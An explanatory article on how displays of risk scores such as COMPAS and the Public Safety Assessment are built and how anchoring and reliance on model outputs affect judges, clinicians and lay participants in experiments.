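# How the display of risk scores and model outputs affects the people who decide

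## From a model's output to what appears on the screen

Courts, hospitals, banks and welfare agencies use statistical models to estimate how likely someone is to miss a hearing, fall ill, default on a loan or come to harm. In most of these settings, a judge, doctor or caseworker (the *decision-maker*) looks at the model's output, adds what they know from elsewhere, and decides. The *display* is everything they see of the output, including numbers, labels, colours, graphs, explanations and warnings, and it seldom shows the model's estimate in its original form. Some displays show a *risk score*, a number that ranks or estimates how likely an outcome is. Others show a *risk category*, a label such as "low" or "high" that covers every score in a set range. Researchers study how the form of the display changes what people believe and do, mostly by showing the same case to different people in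 different ways.

The route from model to display is easy to follow for two American criminal-justice tools because their makers have published most of the steps. Prisons, probation offices and courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, to estimate recidivism, or reoffending. Judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding on what terms to release someone before trial. According to Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*, the Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, created the PSA by gathering records of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and researchers analysed 750,000 of them to find the nine factors that predicted best.

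### The outcome and the time window

A model can predict only what an agency has recorded. The developers of COMPAS designed its general recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years of the assessment, according to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The PSA predicts three outcomes, which are defined in *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an organisation that supports courts using the tool. "Failure to appear" means that a person missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" includes even a citation or summons. The third outcome is an arrest for a violent offence.

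The period covered by a PSA prediction has no fixed length. When Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020) checked the tool against local records in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, they counted events from the first bail hearing until the case closed. Someone whose case lasts a year therefore has far longer to fail than someone whose case lasts a month, but the score does not adjust for the difference.

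The developers' choices leave a gap between what is recorded and what people care about, because an arrest is not the same as a crime. The Champion's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, an article for defence lawyers, even suggests that the tools predict the behaviour of the police. A report's wording can hide this gap. The Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment*, a sample of the report that judges receive, has a column for "New Criminal Activity", although the event it refers to is an arrest.

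Every outcome also has a *base rate*, which is how often it occurs in the whole group the model is applied to. In McLean County, Greiner and his co-authors found that 15.5% of 6,345 released cases had a new arrest, 18.1% had a missed court date and 5.5% had an arrest for violence. Readers need base rates to judge whether a 15% risk is high, but none of the court displays described below shows them.

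### From a probability to a score

The next product is an estimate, which should above all be *calibrated*, meaning that the stated risk matches the observed risk. At every level of risk the model states, about that percentage of cases should have the outcome. For example, about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk should have it. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave everyone the base rate would be calibrated but would not help tell one person from another.

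A risk score can be accurate for a population overall but inaccurate for groups the decision-maker can easily identify, such as age groups. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) followed 16,303 people on probation. Two-year rearrest rates rose from 9.1% at a COMPAS score of 1 to 64.1% at a score of 10, and the actual rate at each score was close to the expected one. But the scale somewhat underestimated rearrest among 16- to 18-year-olds and substantially overestimated it among people in their mid-forties and older.

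Greiner and his co-authors describe another difficulty with pretrial tools. Researchers can observe failures only among people whom judges released. If judges detain the riskiest of the people with a high score, the failure rate for that score is based only on the less risky people who were released.

COMPAS shows its user a decile score from 1 to 10, not a probability. The software multiplies facts such as age and criminal record by weights and adds them up. For general recidivism, the sums ran from −2.84 to 1.87 in Northpointe's reference sample of 7,381 people. To convert a person's sum into a decile, the software ranks the sums of a reference group (the "norm group"), cuts the ranking into ten equal parts, and reports the part into which the person's sum would fall. An 8 means that the person's sum is higher than those of roughly 70% of the norm group, not that the person has an 80% chance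 of rearrest.

Decile ranks don't show how far apart people's underlying scores are. On the general recidivism scale, the top decile covers sums from 0.6 to 1.9, a wider range than deciles 5 to 9 combined, so two people who both score 10 can differ more than a person who scores 5 and one who scores 9. A rank also depends on the norm group, the people with whom a person is compared. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* warns that a low decile on the violence scale need not indicate a low risk if the norm group consists of very violent offenders. The agency's leadership chooses the norm group, from eight available in 2012, so an administrative decision can change a person's score without any change in the person. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's prison and probation assessments, was written to choose whom the state would compare people with in future.

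The PSA converts facts about a defendant into points, and the points into scores. The Montana specimen can be rebuilt by hand from the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The imaginary defendant is over 22, has a misdemeanour conviction and has served a sentence of incarceration; every other factor is absent. For new arrest, the conviction adds 1 point and the sentence 2, and the table converts a total of 3 or 4 points into a score of 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. For failure to appear, the conviction adds 1 point, which becomes a score of 2. The ends of the scale also hide differences here, since any total from 9 to 13 points for new arrest becomes a 6. The developers set the factors, the points and the conversion, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts to alter them.

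### Cut-offs, colours and recommended actions

Northpointe labels COMPAS deciles 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, but the cut-offs are not the same for every scale. On the substance abuse scale, everything from 5 upwards is "highly probable". In Northpointe's sample report, dated 2006, the decision-maker sees a chart with 22 horizontal bars, each running from 1 towards 10 beneath headings such as "Low", "Medium" and "High", and no percentage appears anywhere. The company's guide describes the most basic way to read the chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good".

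It takes a follow-up study to establish what the labels mean, and Lansing did one in New York. Within two years, 16.9% of the low-risk group, 32.7% of the medium-risk group and 53.8% of the high-risk group were rearrested. People labeled "high risk" were therefore only slightly more likely than not to be rearrested in that period.

The PSA's violence flag discards the most detail. The tool computes a score from 1 to 6 for violent arrest, but the report shows only "No" (1 to 3) or "Yes" (4 to 6). A 30-year-old with a current violent charge and one old conviction for theft has 3 points and no flag. If another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, the same person would have 4 points and the same flag as someone with the maximum of 7. In McLean County, flagged people had about three times the violent-arrest rate of the others, a difference of 9 percentage points, which puts the rate for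 the flagged group somewhere near 13 or 14%. The Champion gives a range of 8.6 to 11% for arrests within six months of release. The flag is therefore informative, but most people who get it are not arrested for violence.

Local officials make the final choices. In its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research asks a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others to draw up a grid with the two PSA scores along its sides. The team decides the colour of each box, the name of each release level and the conditions attached to it. A court that is just starting to use the PSA does not know its own success rates, so the organisation suggests that the team consider rates from the places where researchers developed and validated the tool.

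The table below shows how much the display differs among three places for the defendant in the Montana specimen, who has a 2 for failure to appear, a 3 for new arrest and no flag. The second row comes from Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* and the third from the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*.

| Place | Stated chance of no new arrest | Level shown |
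|---|---|---|
| Montana | 75% | Pretrial Monitoring Level 1, Passive |
| Boone County | 87% | Release Level 1: own recognisance, no supervision |
| New Orleans | Not shown | Risk Level II: release with administrative supervision |

People with the same score of 3 have a 25% chance of a new arrest in one place and a 13% chance in another. Defendants, policing and the length of cases may all differ between the two places, and a judge who sees only the 3 cannot tell how likely a new arrest is. New Orleans also hides differences between defendants by calling the boxes in the grid "risk levels". Someone who scores 5 for missing court and 2 for new arrest is at Risk Level III, and so is someone who scores 2 for missing court and 4 for new arrest, although the first person may mainly need reminders. A violence flag raises anyone by one level, and Level V leads to a detention hearing, but Advancing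 Pretrial Policy & Research advises courts never to put detention in the grid.

The same score can be presented as a risk or as a likelihood of success. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) described higher scores as "a greater level of risk". The 2022 guidance recommends that courts express the same scores as a likelihood of success, which is why Montana's judges read "75% Likely Arrest-Free".

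### One person at 20%

Suppose a calibrated model predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The base rate is 10%, and the model gives one person a 20% risk. When the agency sorts everyone into ten equal-sized groups from lowest to highest risk, the average risks in the groups are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 20 and 33%, which average to the 10% base rate. The agency could put any of the following on the screen, and all of them would be correct.

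- **"20%"** gives the probability and leaves out whom it refers to and over what period. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a review for people who design aids for patients, describe what can follow. Patients who hear that a drug carries a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem may think of 30% of their own sexual encounters, when the doctor means 30% of the patients who take it.
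- **"20 in 100 people with this score"** names the group. It still needs "within two years".
- **"Twice the average"** compares the person with the base rate and omits both figures. It would fit 2% against 1% equally well.
- **"9 out of 10"** is the person's decile. A reader who takes it for a probability will believe 90%.
- **"High risk"** follows if the agency uses the COMPAS cut-offs, under which the top three groups share the label. Their average risk is 22%, and the group averages run from 13% to 33%.

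A decision-maker can read the 20% directly from the first two formats, and can work it out from "twice the average" if they know the base rate. Working it out from "9 out of 10" or "high risk" requires a table of observed rates. What people assume without that table is a separate subject, and so is the effect of a recommended action, which includes someone's judgment of how much risk is too much.

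### Measuring what people do with the display

Experimenters mostly rely on two measures. The *weight of advice* requires two estimates from the same person, one before and one after seeing the model's:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a probation officer first estimates 40%, then sees the model's score of 20% and settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 40) ÷ (20 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted its score. The weight is undefined when the officer's first estimate equals the model's score, because the formula would divide by zero.

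The *anchoring index* compares groups and needs no first estimate. Experimenters show some people a high number and others a low one for the same case:

Anchoring index = (average estimate after the high number − average estimate after the low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

If people who see 30% estimate 28% on average, and people who see 10% estimate 18%, the index is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. *Anchoring* means moving an estimate towards a number seen beforehand by more than the information in that number justifies. Any movement towards a number rolled on dice is therefore an error, but some movement towards a good model's output is learning, which the index cannot separate from anchoring.

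For the same reason, a high weight of advice is not good in itself. People can go wrong by *over-reliance*, following the model when it is wrong, or by *under-reliance*, departing from it when it is right. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases and encourages them to *override* it in those cases, that is, to depart from what the score indicates. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Staff who never override it get 80 right. Staff who override it ten times, always when it is wrong, get 90 right. Staff who follow the model just as often but pick their ten overrides at random will, on average, change eight right answers to wrong and two wrong answers to right, which leaves them with 74.

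The definitions need more care with probabilities, because a single case can hardly prove a probability wrong. If the person at 20% is arrested, the model has not failed, since one in five such people would be expected to be arrested. Researchers can identify error only across many cases, or when they have altered the displayed number themselves.

A decision-maker should start with the 20% as the estimate and adjust it only for information the model did not use. Suppose the officer learns such a fact and, among people with this score, it is twice as common in those who go on to be arrested as in those who do not. The odds of 20 to 80 become 40 to 80, and the estimate should rise to 33%. A fact the model has already used should not change the estimate, but it can be hard to disregard. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a man of 51, first arrested at 33, with five arrests for assault,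 weapons and similar offences. He is in the top decile for history of violence but only the third for risk of future violence, largely because of his age; at 25, with a first arrest at 16, he would be in the eighth. An officer who raises the estimate because of his record is counting that record twice. But an officer in New York who has a 50-year-old's general recidivism score and Lansing's figures would have good reason to estimate a lower risk than the scale does.

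## How a displayed number pulls a person's estimate

Seeing a number before making an estimate tends to change the estimate, sometimes even when the number has nothing to do with the question. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the share. People estimated 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65. The anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the numbers shown, was 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36.

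When a number from a spun wheel shifts people's estimates, the shift can't be explained as a reasonable response to evidence. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) contrasts the wheel with asking people whether Elvis Presley died before or after the age of 75. People asked that question may suppose that the questioner had a reason for choosing 75, which would make the number evidence about his age at death.

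Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested the idea in sentencing in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006). Their participants were legal professionals, though many retellings call them all judges. They read about a shoplifter, threw a pair of loaded dice and then chose a prison sentence. Those who threw a low number chose five months on average, and those who threw a high number chose eight.

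### What later studies found

The overall anchoring effect has held up well, but the effect of random numbers looks less certain. Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. If that were the difference between seeing a high number and a low one, about 80% of people who saw the high number would give a higher estimate than the average person who saw the low one. However, chance explains almost none of the variation among the results, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular display.

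The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when people saw it without comparing it with anything, and when it measured something other than what they were estimating. It was also smaller when people had incentives. Few of these conditions apply to a risk score. The score is about the person the officer is judging, usually on the scale the officer is using, and the officer is supposed to look at it. Displays like these should therefore have the strongest effects, but a risk score also carries information, so it is harder to call the effect a mistake.

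Some people may be more prone to anchoring than others, but nobody can yet identify them with confidence. Röseler (2024) collected a large set of individual susceptibility scores and found that most of the tasks measured susceptibility very unreliably. If an agency used a short test to identify easily anchored staff, the results would mostly reflect chance.

### Why the estimate moves

Psychologists have offered three main explanations. They have different consequences for anyone who designs a display.

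**Insufficient adjustment** means that people start from the displayed number and move away from it in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a probation officer would accept any risk estimate between 20% and 40%. If the display shows 70%, the officer moves down and stops at 40%, but if it shows 5%, the officer moves up and stops at 20%. The pull should be greatest for officers with only a vague idea of the risk, because they find the widest range of values plausible.

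In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this account's prediction that people with less time should take fewer steps and end up nearer the number. In four studies with 898 participants, they found no such effect. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of half or double the true length. The high hints raised estimates by 1,567 km on average, but hurried participants were no more affected than the rest. The hurried participants finished in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. Röseler and his co-authors would discard the present version of the model, but they still expect some model of adjustment to succeed.

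In **selective recall**, which psychologists call selective accessibility, people test whether the displayed number could be right and so think of facts that fit it. For example, an officer would remember a person's old assault after seeing a 9, but their steady job after seeing a 3. This was the leading explanation of how numbers supplied by an experimenter affect estimates, but Röseler and his co-authors regard it as falsified, citing failed replications by Harris and colleagues (2019) and later work by Bahník (2021).

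In the **scale distortion** account, which Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012, a displayed number changes the number a person uses to express their impression of a case, but not the impression itself. A moderately worried officer who has just seen a 9 writes down a 6 instead of a 5, because 5 looks small next to 9.

If scale distortion is the correct explanation, a displayed score could change the officer's written rating without changing whom the officer would release. If the explanation is insufficient adjustment or selective recall, the officer's belief has changed, and decisions should change too. An experiment that collects only ratings cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Most experiments on anchoring to risk scores collect estimates or ratings, so their results are better evidence of what people write than of what they would do.

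### COMPAS scores moved by three points

In *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Vaccaro (2019) tested whether risk scores act as anchors. The participants were lay people in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. They judged 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, drawn at random from a set of records the news organisation ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS. The set was limited to Black and white defendants and left out cannabis charges, which had confused people in a pilot.

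Each profile was a short paragraph giving the defendant's race, sex, age, charge, number of earlier convictions and juvenile record. A line below it explained that COMPAS uses machine learning to predict whether someone will commit a crime within two years, and a score followed. Participants gave their own risk score and said whether they thought the defendant would reoffend. They earned $1, plus $2 if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

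One group of participants saw each defendant's actual COMPAS score lowered by 3, to a minimum of 0, and the other saw it raised by 3, to a maximum of 10. Everything else about the 40 defendants was the same for both groups. The low-score group gave an average rating of 3.88 (95% confidence interval 3.39 to 4.36), and the high-score group gave an average of 5.96 (5.36 to 6.56). Participants only sometimes noticed the scores' influence.

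Vaccaro reports that ratings in the low-score group were 42.3% lower than in the high-score group, but that figure comes from dividing the 2.08-point gap by 4.92, the midpoint between the two averages. "Lower than" would normally imply dividing by the high-score group's average of 5.96, which gives a difference of 35%.

The reported anchoring index, averaged over the 40 defendants, is 56.71%, and it is hard to reconcile with the average ratings. If every pair of displayed scores had been 6 points apart, the index would be 2.08 ÷ 6, or 35%. The limits at 0 and 10 bring some pairs closer together, which raises the index:

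| Actual COMPAS score | Low version | High version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 to 7 | 3 points lower | 3 points higher | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

If the defendants were spread evenly over the ten scores, the average gap would be 5.1 points and the index about 41%. An index of 57% would require an average gap of about 3.7, which is smaller than the gap for any score except 10. Averaging 40 separate indexes gives extra weight to the pairs with small gaps, but even then, reaching 57% would require more than a quarter of the total movement to come from defendants with a 10, and all of the rest from defendants with a 1 or a 9. Such a distribution is very unlikely in a random sample, so an index of 35 to 41% is the safer reading.

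Even at 35%, the experiment leaves little doubt that the scores caused the difference, since the two groups judged the same people. It is less clear that the participants made a mistake, because they had been told that the number came from software built to predict reoffending, and nothing on the screen suggested that anyone had altered it.

### How far a person should move

Collins's general objection is that using information is not a bias just because the information turns out to be wrong. His main example is a pair of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. Both times the researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate, although it did much worse in the main task. In the first experiment, which varied how much time the workers had, the researchers reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions, lowering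 its accuracy to 58%. In the second, they trained the model without three facts that the workers could see, such as the student's hours of study, and it was right only about 60% of the time. Workers with this model did worse than unaided workers on the cases where it was wrong, which the researchers attributed to anchoring bias.

Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a student will fail, but the model predicts a pass. If the model is 85% accurate and its errors are unrelated to the worker's, the odds of a pass are (85 ÷ 15) × (40 ÷ 60), or about 3.8 to 1. The worker should put the chance of a pass at 79% and follow the model. Collins also points out that the workers with the model did much better on cases where it was right. The changes that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

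For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much weight the model deserves. Suppose that the person and the model each estimate the same quantity, that neither is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one's error on a case tells you nothing about the other's. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two, with weight *w* on the model and 1 − *w* on the person's own estimate. The variance of its error (the average squared error) is

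*w*² × model's error variance + (1 − *w*)² × own error variance

and this is smallest when

*w* = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + model's error variance)

If the person's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 20 points and the model's have a spread of 10, the best weight to give the model's estimate is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8. The combined estimate then has an error spread of 8.9 points, a little better than the model alone. With a weight of 0.57 the spread is 10.3, slightly worse than copying the model, and any weight below 0.6 is also worse than copying.

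When everyone averages in this way, the anchoring index equals the weight on the displayed number. If the errors were similar to those in the example, the 57% that Vaccaro reports would therefore be too little movement, and the 35 to 41% that fits the average ratings would fall even further short. Nobody knows the participants' actual error spreads, but Vaccaro found that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly in 65.0% of cases, compared with 54.2% for unaided participants. This suggests a weight above one half for genuine COMPAS scores.

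Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a probation officer and a model that both rely on someone's age and criminal record will tend to make the same errors. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model would rise from 0.8 to 1, because the officer's estimate would add nothing. The officer's estimate deserves more weight when the officer has information the model lacks. The formula also fails if the model is systematically wrong for people like the one being assessed, as COMPAS was for older probationers in New York.

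People mostly give modest weight to advice, measured as how far they move from their first estimate toward the advised one, where 0 is no movement and 1 is full adoption. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier averages of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from algorithms and 0.54 for family doctors who saw an AI's estimates of cancer risk. The paper uses 0.5 as a rough standard for rational use, but that is right only if the person and the advisor are equally accurate.

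People may underuse advice because their own first estimate is also an anchor. Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022), asked participants from South Korean universities to rate companies' credit, showed them an AI's rating and let them revise. Participants were more likely to revise when the AI's rating was far from their own, but their final ratings stayed close to their first ones. They relied less on their first ratings when they could also see the company's rating from the previous year.

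### Separating bias from sound updating

An experiment can identify a bias only if it establishes how far people's estimates should have moved. This is clearest with random numbers, which should not move estimates at all, but they are also among the cases where Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects or none. For informative numbers, researchers need another standard. They can give people a way to check the number, vary its accuracy or what people know about it, or calculate what a person with the same information should believe.

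Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. The task resembles checking figures that a language model has pulled from a document. Participants could find the right figure in the table, so accepting a wrong one was an error however reliable they thought the AI was.

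Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. This suggests that much of the over-reliance came from people saving effort, because anchoring alone would not predict that difference. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors.

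**Advice of varying quality.** In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had 1,156 lay people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants, some with a risk score and some without. They measured the score's influence as a weight of advice, usually replacing the person's own first estimate with the average estimate of people who had not seen the score. They then tested whether the score had more influence on cases where it turned out to be more accurate. They made ten comparisons, one for each of five ways of presenting the score in each setting. The influence was greater in one, smaller in three and no different in six.

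This was a demanding test because Green and Chen judged each score's accuracy by the outcome of that one case, which no participant could know in advance. A correct 20% risk estimate therefore counted as a poor prediction whenever the person was arrested. The averages are more informative. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, people averaged 0.750 without the score and 0.774 when they were simply shown it, while the score alone averaged 0.803. Seeing the score made people's estimates more accurate on average, but they would have done better by moving further toward it.

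Green and Chen also found that the score's influence differed by the defendant's race. When people saw the score as a plain number and it was higher than their usual estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, about a fourfold difference. Sound updating can hardly explain this. The model did not use race, although the profiles mentioned it.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 lay people each looked at 160 photographs and estimated the chance that the person shown was over 21. After each estimate, an AI told them "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their answer. About half the participants had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, along with separate rates for people over and under 21, but this hardly affected how they revised. At the end, they estimated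 on average that the AI had been right 68% of the time, compared with 67% among those who had been told nothing about its accuracy.

The rates given to the informed group can be used to calculate how far an estimate should move. The AI answered "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for about 30% of those who were not, so that answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. An estimate of 2.5% should therefore rise to about 7%, and an estimate of 45% to about 69%. In the combined results of both groups, people who had been nearly certain that someone was under 21 raised their estimates too much, from 2.5% to 31.8% on average, while those who had been just below 50% raised theirs too little, by only about 8 points.

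That standard assumes that people were right as often as their first estimates implied and that their errors were independent of the AI's. Probably neither assumption is quite true. Only 62% of the first estimates were on the correct side of 50%, so many of the people who were nearly certain were overconfident, and a large revision may have been sensible for them. The small revisions by people who were unsure are harder to justify. After revising, participants were right 66% of the time, whereas following the AI every time would have made them right 76% of the time. The AI's advice was a label, so these results concern updating in general and not the pull of a particular number.

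In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various diseases. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them. Their accuracy did not improve on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. It rose when the AI was confident and fell when the AI was uncertain. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

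Agarwal and his co-authors attribute this result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came largely from the same X-ray. The second error could have made their judgments worse, but the first alone could not, because even a small adjustment towards good information helps.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a radiologist and an AI each estimate a patient's risk at 30% from the same image. If they had used entirely separate evidence, the two estimates together would imply a risk of 62%. If they had both used the same features of the image, the combined risk would still be 30%. A radiologist who counts the shared evidence twice can therefore be too certain even while giving the AI too little weight.

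This helps with the dispute over whether people rely on models too much or too little. A single figure for the weight a person gives a model can hide both problems, because the same person may be too slow to follow a model that disagrees with them and too reassured by one that agrees. Double-counting a criminal record, which was described earlier for probation officers using COMPAS, is the same mistake.

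Rosbach and her co-authors asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people judged the images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the person's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was lower, but still above zero, when its number would have made the person's estimate worse.

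The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's pull. People's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. The AI's number and the second estimate would both tend to be near the true percentage, so the calculation would give the AI some weight even if nobody had looked at its number. Some of the changes of mind would probably also have happened without the AI. A tumour share of 25% is the threshold for one kind of DNA test, and in 38 of 560 judgements a person moved from the right side of it to the wrong side when the AI was wrong too. In another 29, a person moved to the right side when the AI was correct. The average error still fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points in the images without a time limit.

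The pull may depend on other details of the display, such as whether the number comes before or after the facts. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a number affected people more when it came first.

A language model's advice may itself have been pulled by a number. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a version of the dice experiment in which researchers gave an AI model a description of a shoplifting case and added one sentence stating the total of two dice. The model's answers shifted in the same direction as those of the legal professionals in 2006. If a caseworker mentions an old score or a colleague's guess when asking such a model for an estimate, the answer may partly repeat that number, and the caseworker could easily mistake it for a second opinion.

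## Weakening the pull: judging first, taking time and written warnings

Researchers and courts have tried to weaken the pull of a displayed score by asking people to judge the case first, by giving them more time and by attaching written warnings. Any of these can backfire, because a person who follows a model less often may also follow it less often when it is right. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, set out the trade-off for yes-or-no cases:

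Accuracy = (share of cases the model gets right × how often the person then agrees with it) + (share it gets wrong × how often the person then disagrees with it)

In the earlier example of a model that is right in 80 of 100 cases, staff who overrode it ten times at random got 74 right. If a countermeasure leads them to override it twenty times at random, they get 68 right: 64 where they follow the model and 4 where they override it. Because this model is right four times as often as it is wrong, a drop of one percentage point in how often staff accept its right answers cancels the benefit of a four-point drop in how often they accept its wrong ones. A countermeasure therefore helps only if it makes people selective about when they disagree.

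Collins doubts that weakening the pull is usually the right aim. He cites a 2024 review of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The model is the better one in most statistical tasks, so he thinks people more often depart from it too much than too little. On that view, a countermeasure that lowers reliance should count as a success only if it also improves accuracy.

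### Judging before seeing the score

If the display hides the score until the decision-maker has entered a judgement, the score can't serve as a starting point or affect how they read the file. But the first judgement can itself influence the final decision. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, credit raters stayed close to their own first ratings after they saw an AI's.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) compared the two orders in a vignette study, in which people judge short written cases. The 531 participants were lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the cases described real offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each of 40 offenders, participants estimated the chance of a new arrest within three years and predicted whether one had happened. They judged the first 14 without help and learned the outcome each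 time. For the next 25, they had a percentage from a statistical tool. One group of 260 saw it next to the offender's profile, while the other 271 participants answered first, then saw it and could revise their answers. The scores were genuine, and the researchers used a chart to explain that the tool was well calibrated.

The tool influenced both groups, even though the paper reports that participants "do not anchor" on it. People in the judge-first group were on average 18.8 percentage points away from the tool's percentage before they saw it and 13.3 points away after revising, a shift of about 5.5 points. People who saw the percentage at once ended up 16.1 points away. Because the groups were assigned at random, these people would presumably also have been about 18.8 points away without the tool, so it shifted them by about 2.7 points. Fogliato and colleagues therefore found that seeing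 the percentage first reduced the tool's influence instead of adding to it.

This is compatible with Vaccaro's experiment with altered COMPAS scores, because a study can find no effect of order even when the score strongly affects people's estimates. Suppose that everyone would estimate 50% unaided and moves 30% of the way towards the tool's score, whichever order they see things in. If the tool shows its genuine score of 30%, both of Fogliato's groups end at 44%, and the order appears to make no difference. If an experimenter instead alters the score, showing some people 40% and others 20%, they end at 47% and 41%, which is an anchoring index of 0.3.

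It is less clear why judging first increased the movement towards the tool. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who saw the score at once may have wanted to show that they weren't just copying it, while people who had already given their own answer felt free to accept it. They also suggest that judging first let people notice how often the tool agreed with them, but those people did not report significantly more trust in it. The procedure itself may also have contributed, because asking someone the same question again, straight after showing them a new number, implies that a different answer would be welcome.

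Moving further toward the tool's prediction was probably the better response in this study. The tool used everything in the profile and some further details of the criminal record, so participants had little reason to depart from its prediction. The tool was right about 66% of the time, but participants were right 57.6% of the time if they judged first and 57.4% if they did not. No other measure of accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

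One reason is that people's estimates moved more than their yes-or-no predictions. Participants who judged first changed only 10.2% of those predictions after seeing the tool's percentage, and their agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. These figures imply that roughly a third of the changes went against the tool. Many participants did not connect the two answers as the researchers expected. In about a quarter of the cases where they put the risk below 50%, they still predicted an arrest.

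Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, also had people judge first, but showed them the tool's yes-or-no prediction instead of a percentage. People who changed their answers often did so to match the tool. Fogliato and colleagues think the difference in display explains the different results. This seems likely, since a reader can't tell from a 45% risk which answer the tool would give.

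Judges' decisions may depend less on estimates of risk than lay people's predictions do. In the Pennsylvania records, judges imprisoned 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although the two groups had similar rates of new arrests (47% and 45%). The seriousness of the offence clearly mattered to these judges independently of risk. Changing the order of the display could therefore alter a judge's estimate of risk without changing the sentence.

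Other experiments on order have had different results. In Green and Chen's study of defendants and loan applicants, people predicted better when they judged before seeing the score. In the experiment in *Bias by Necessity*, 289 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how long the Mississippi is. They saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after some background information. When the number came first, their answers were 51% of the way from it to the truth, compared with 68% when it came after the information. A number shown early therefore influenced answers more, at least when it was clearly wrong.

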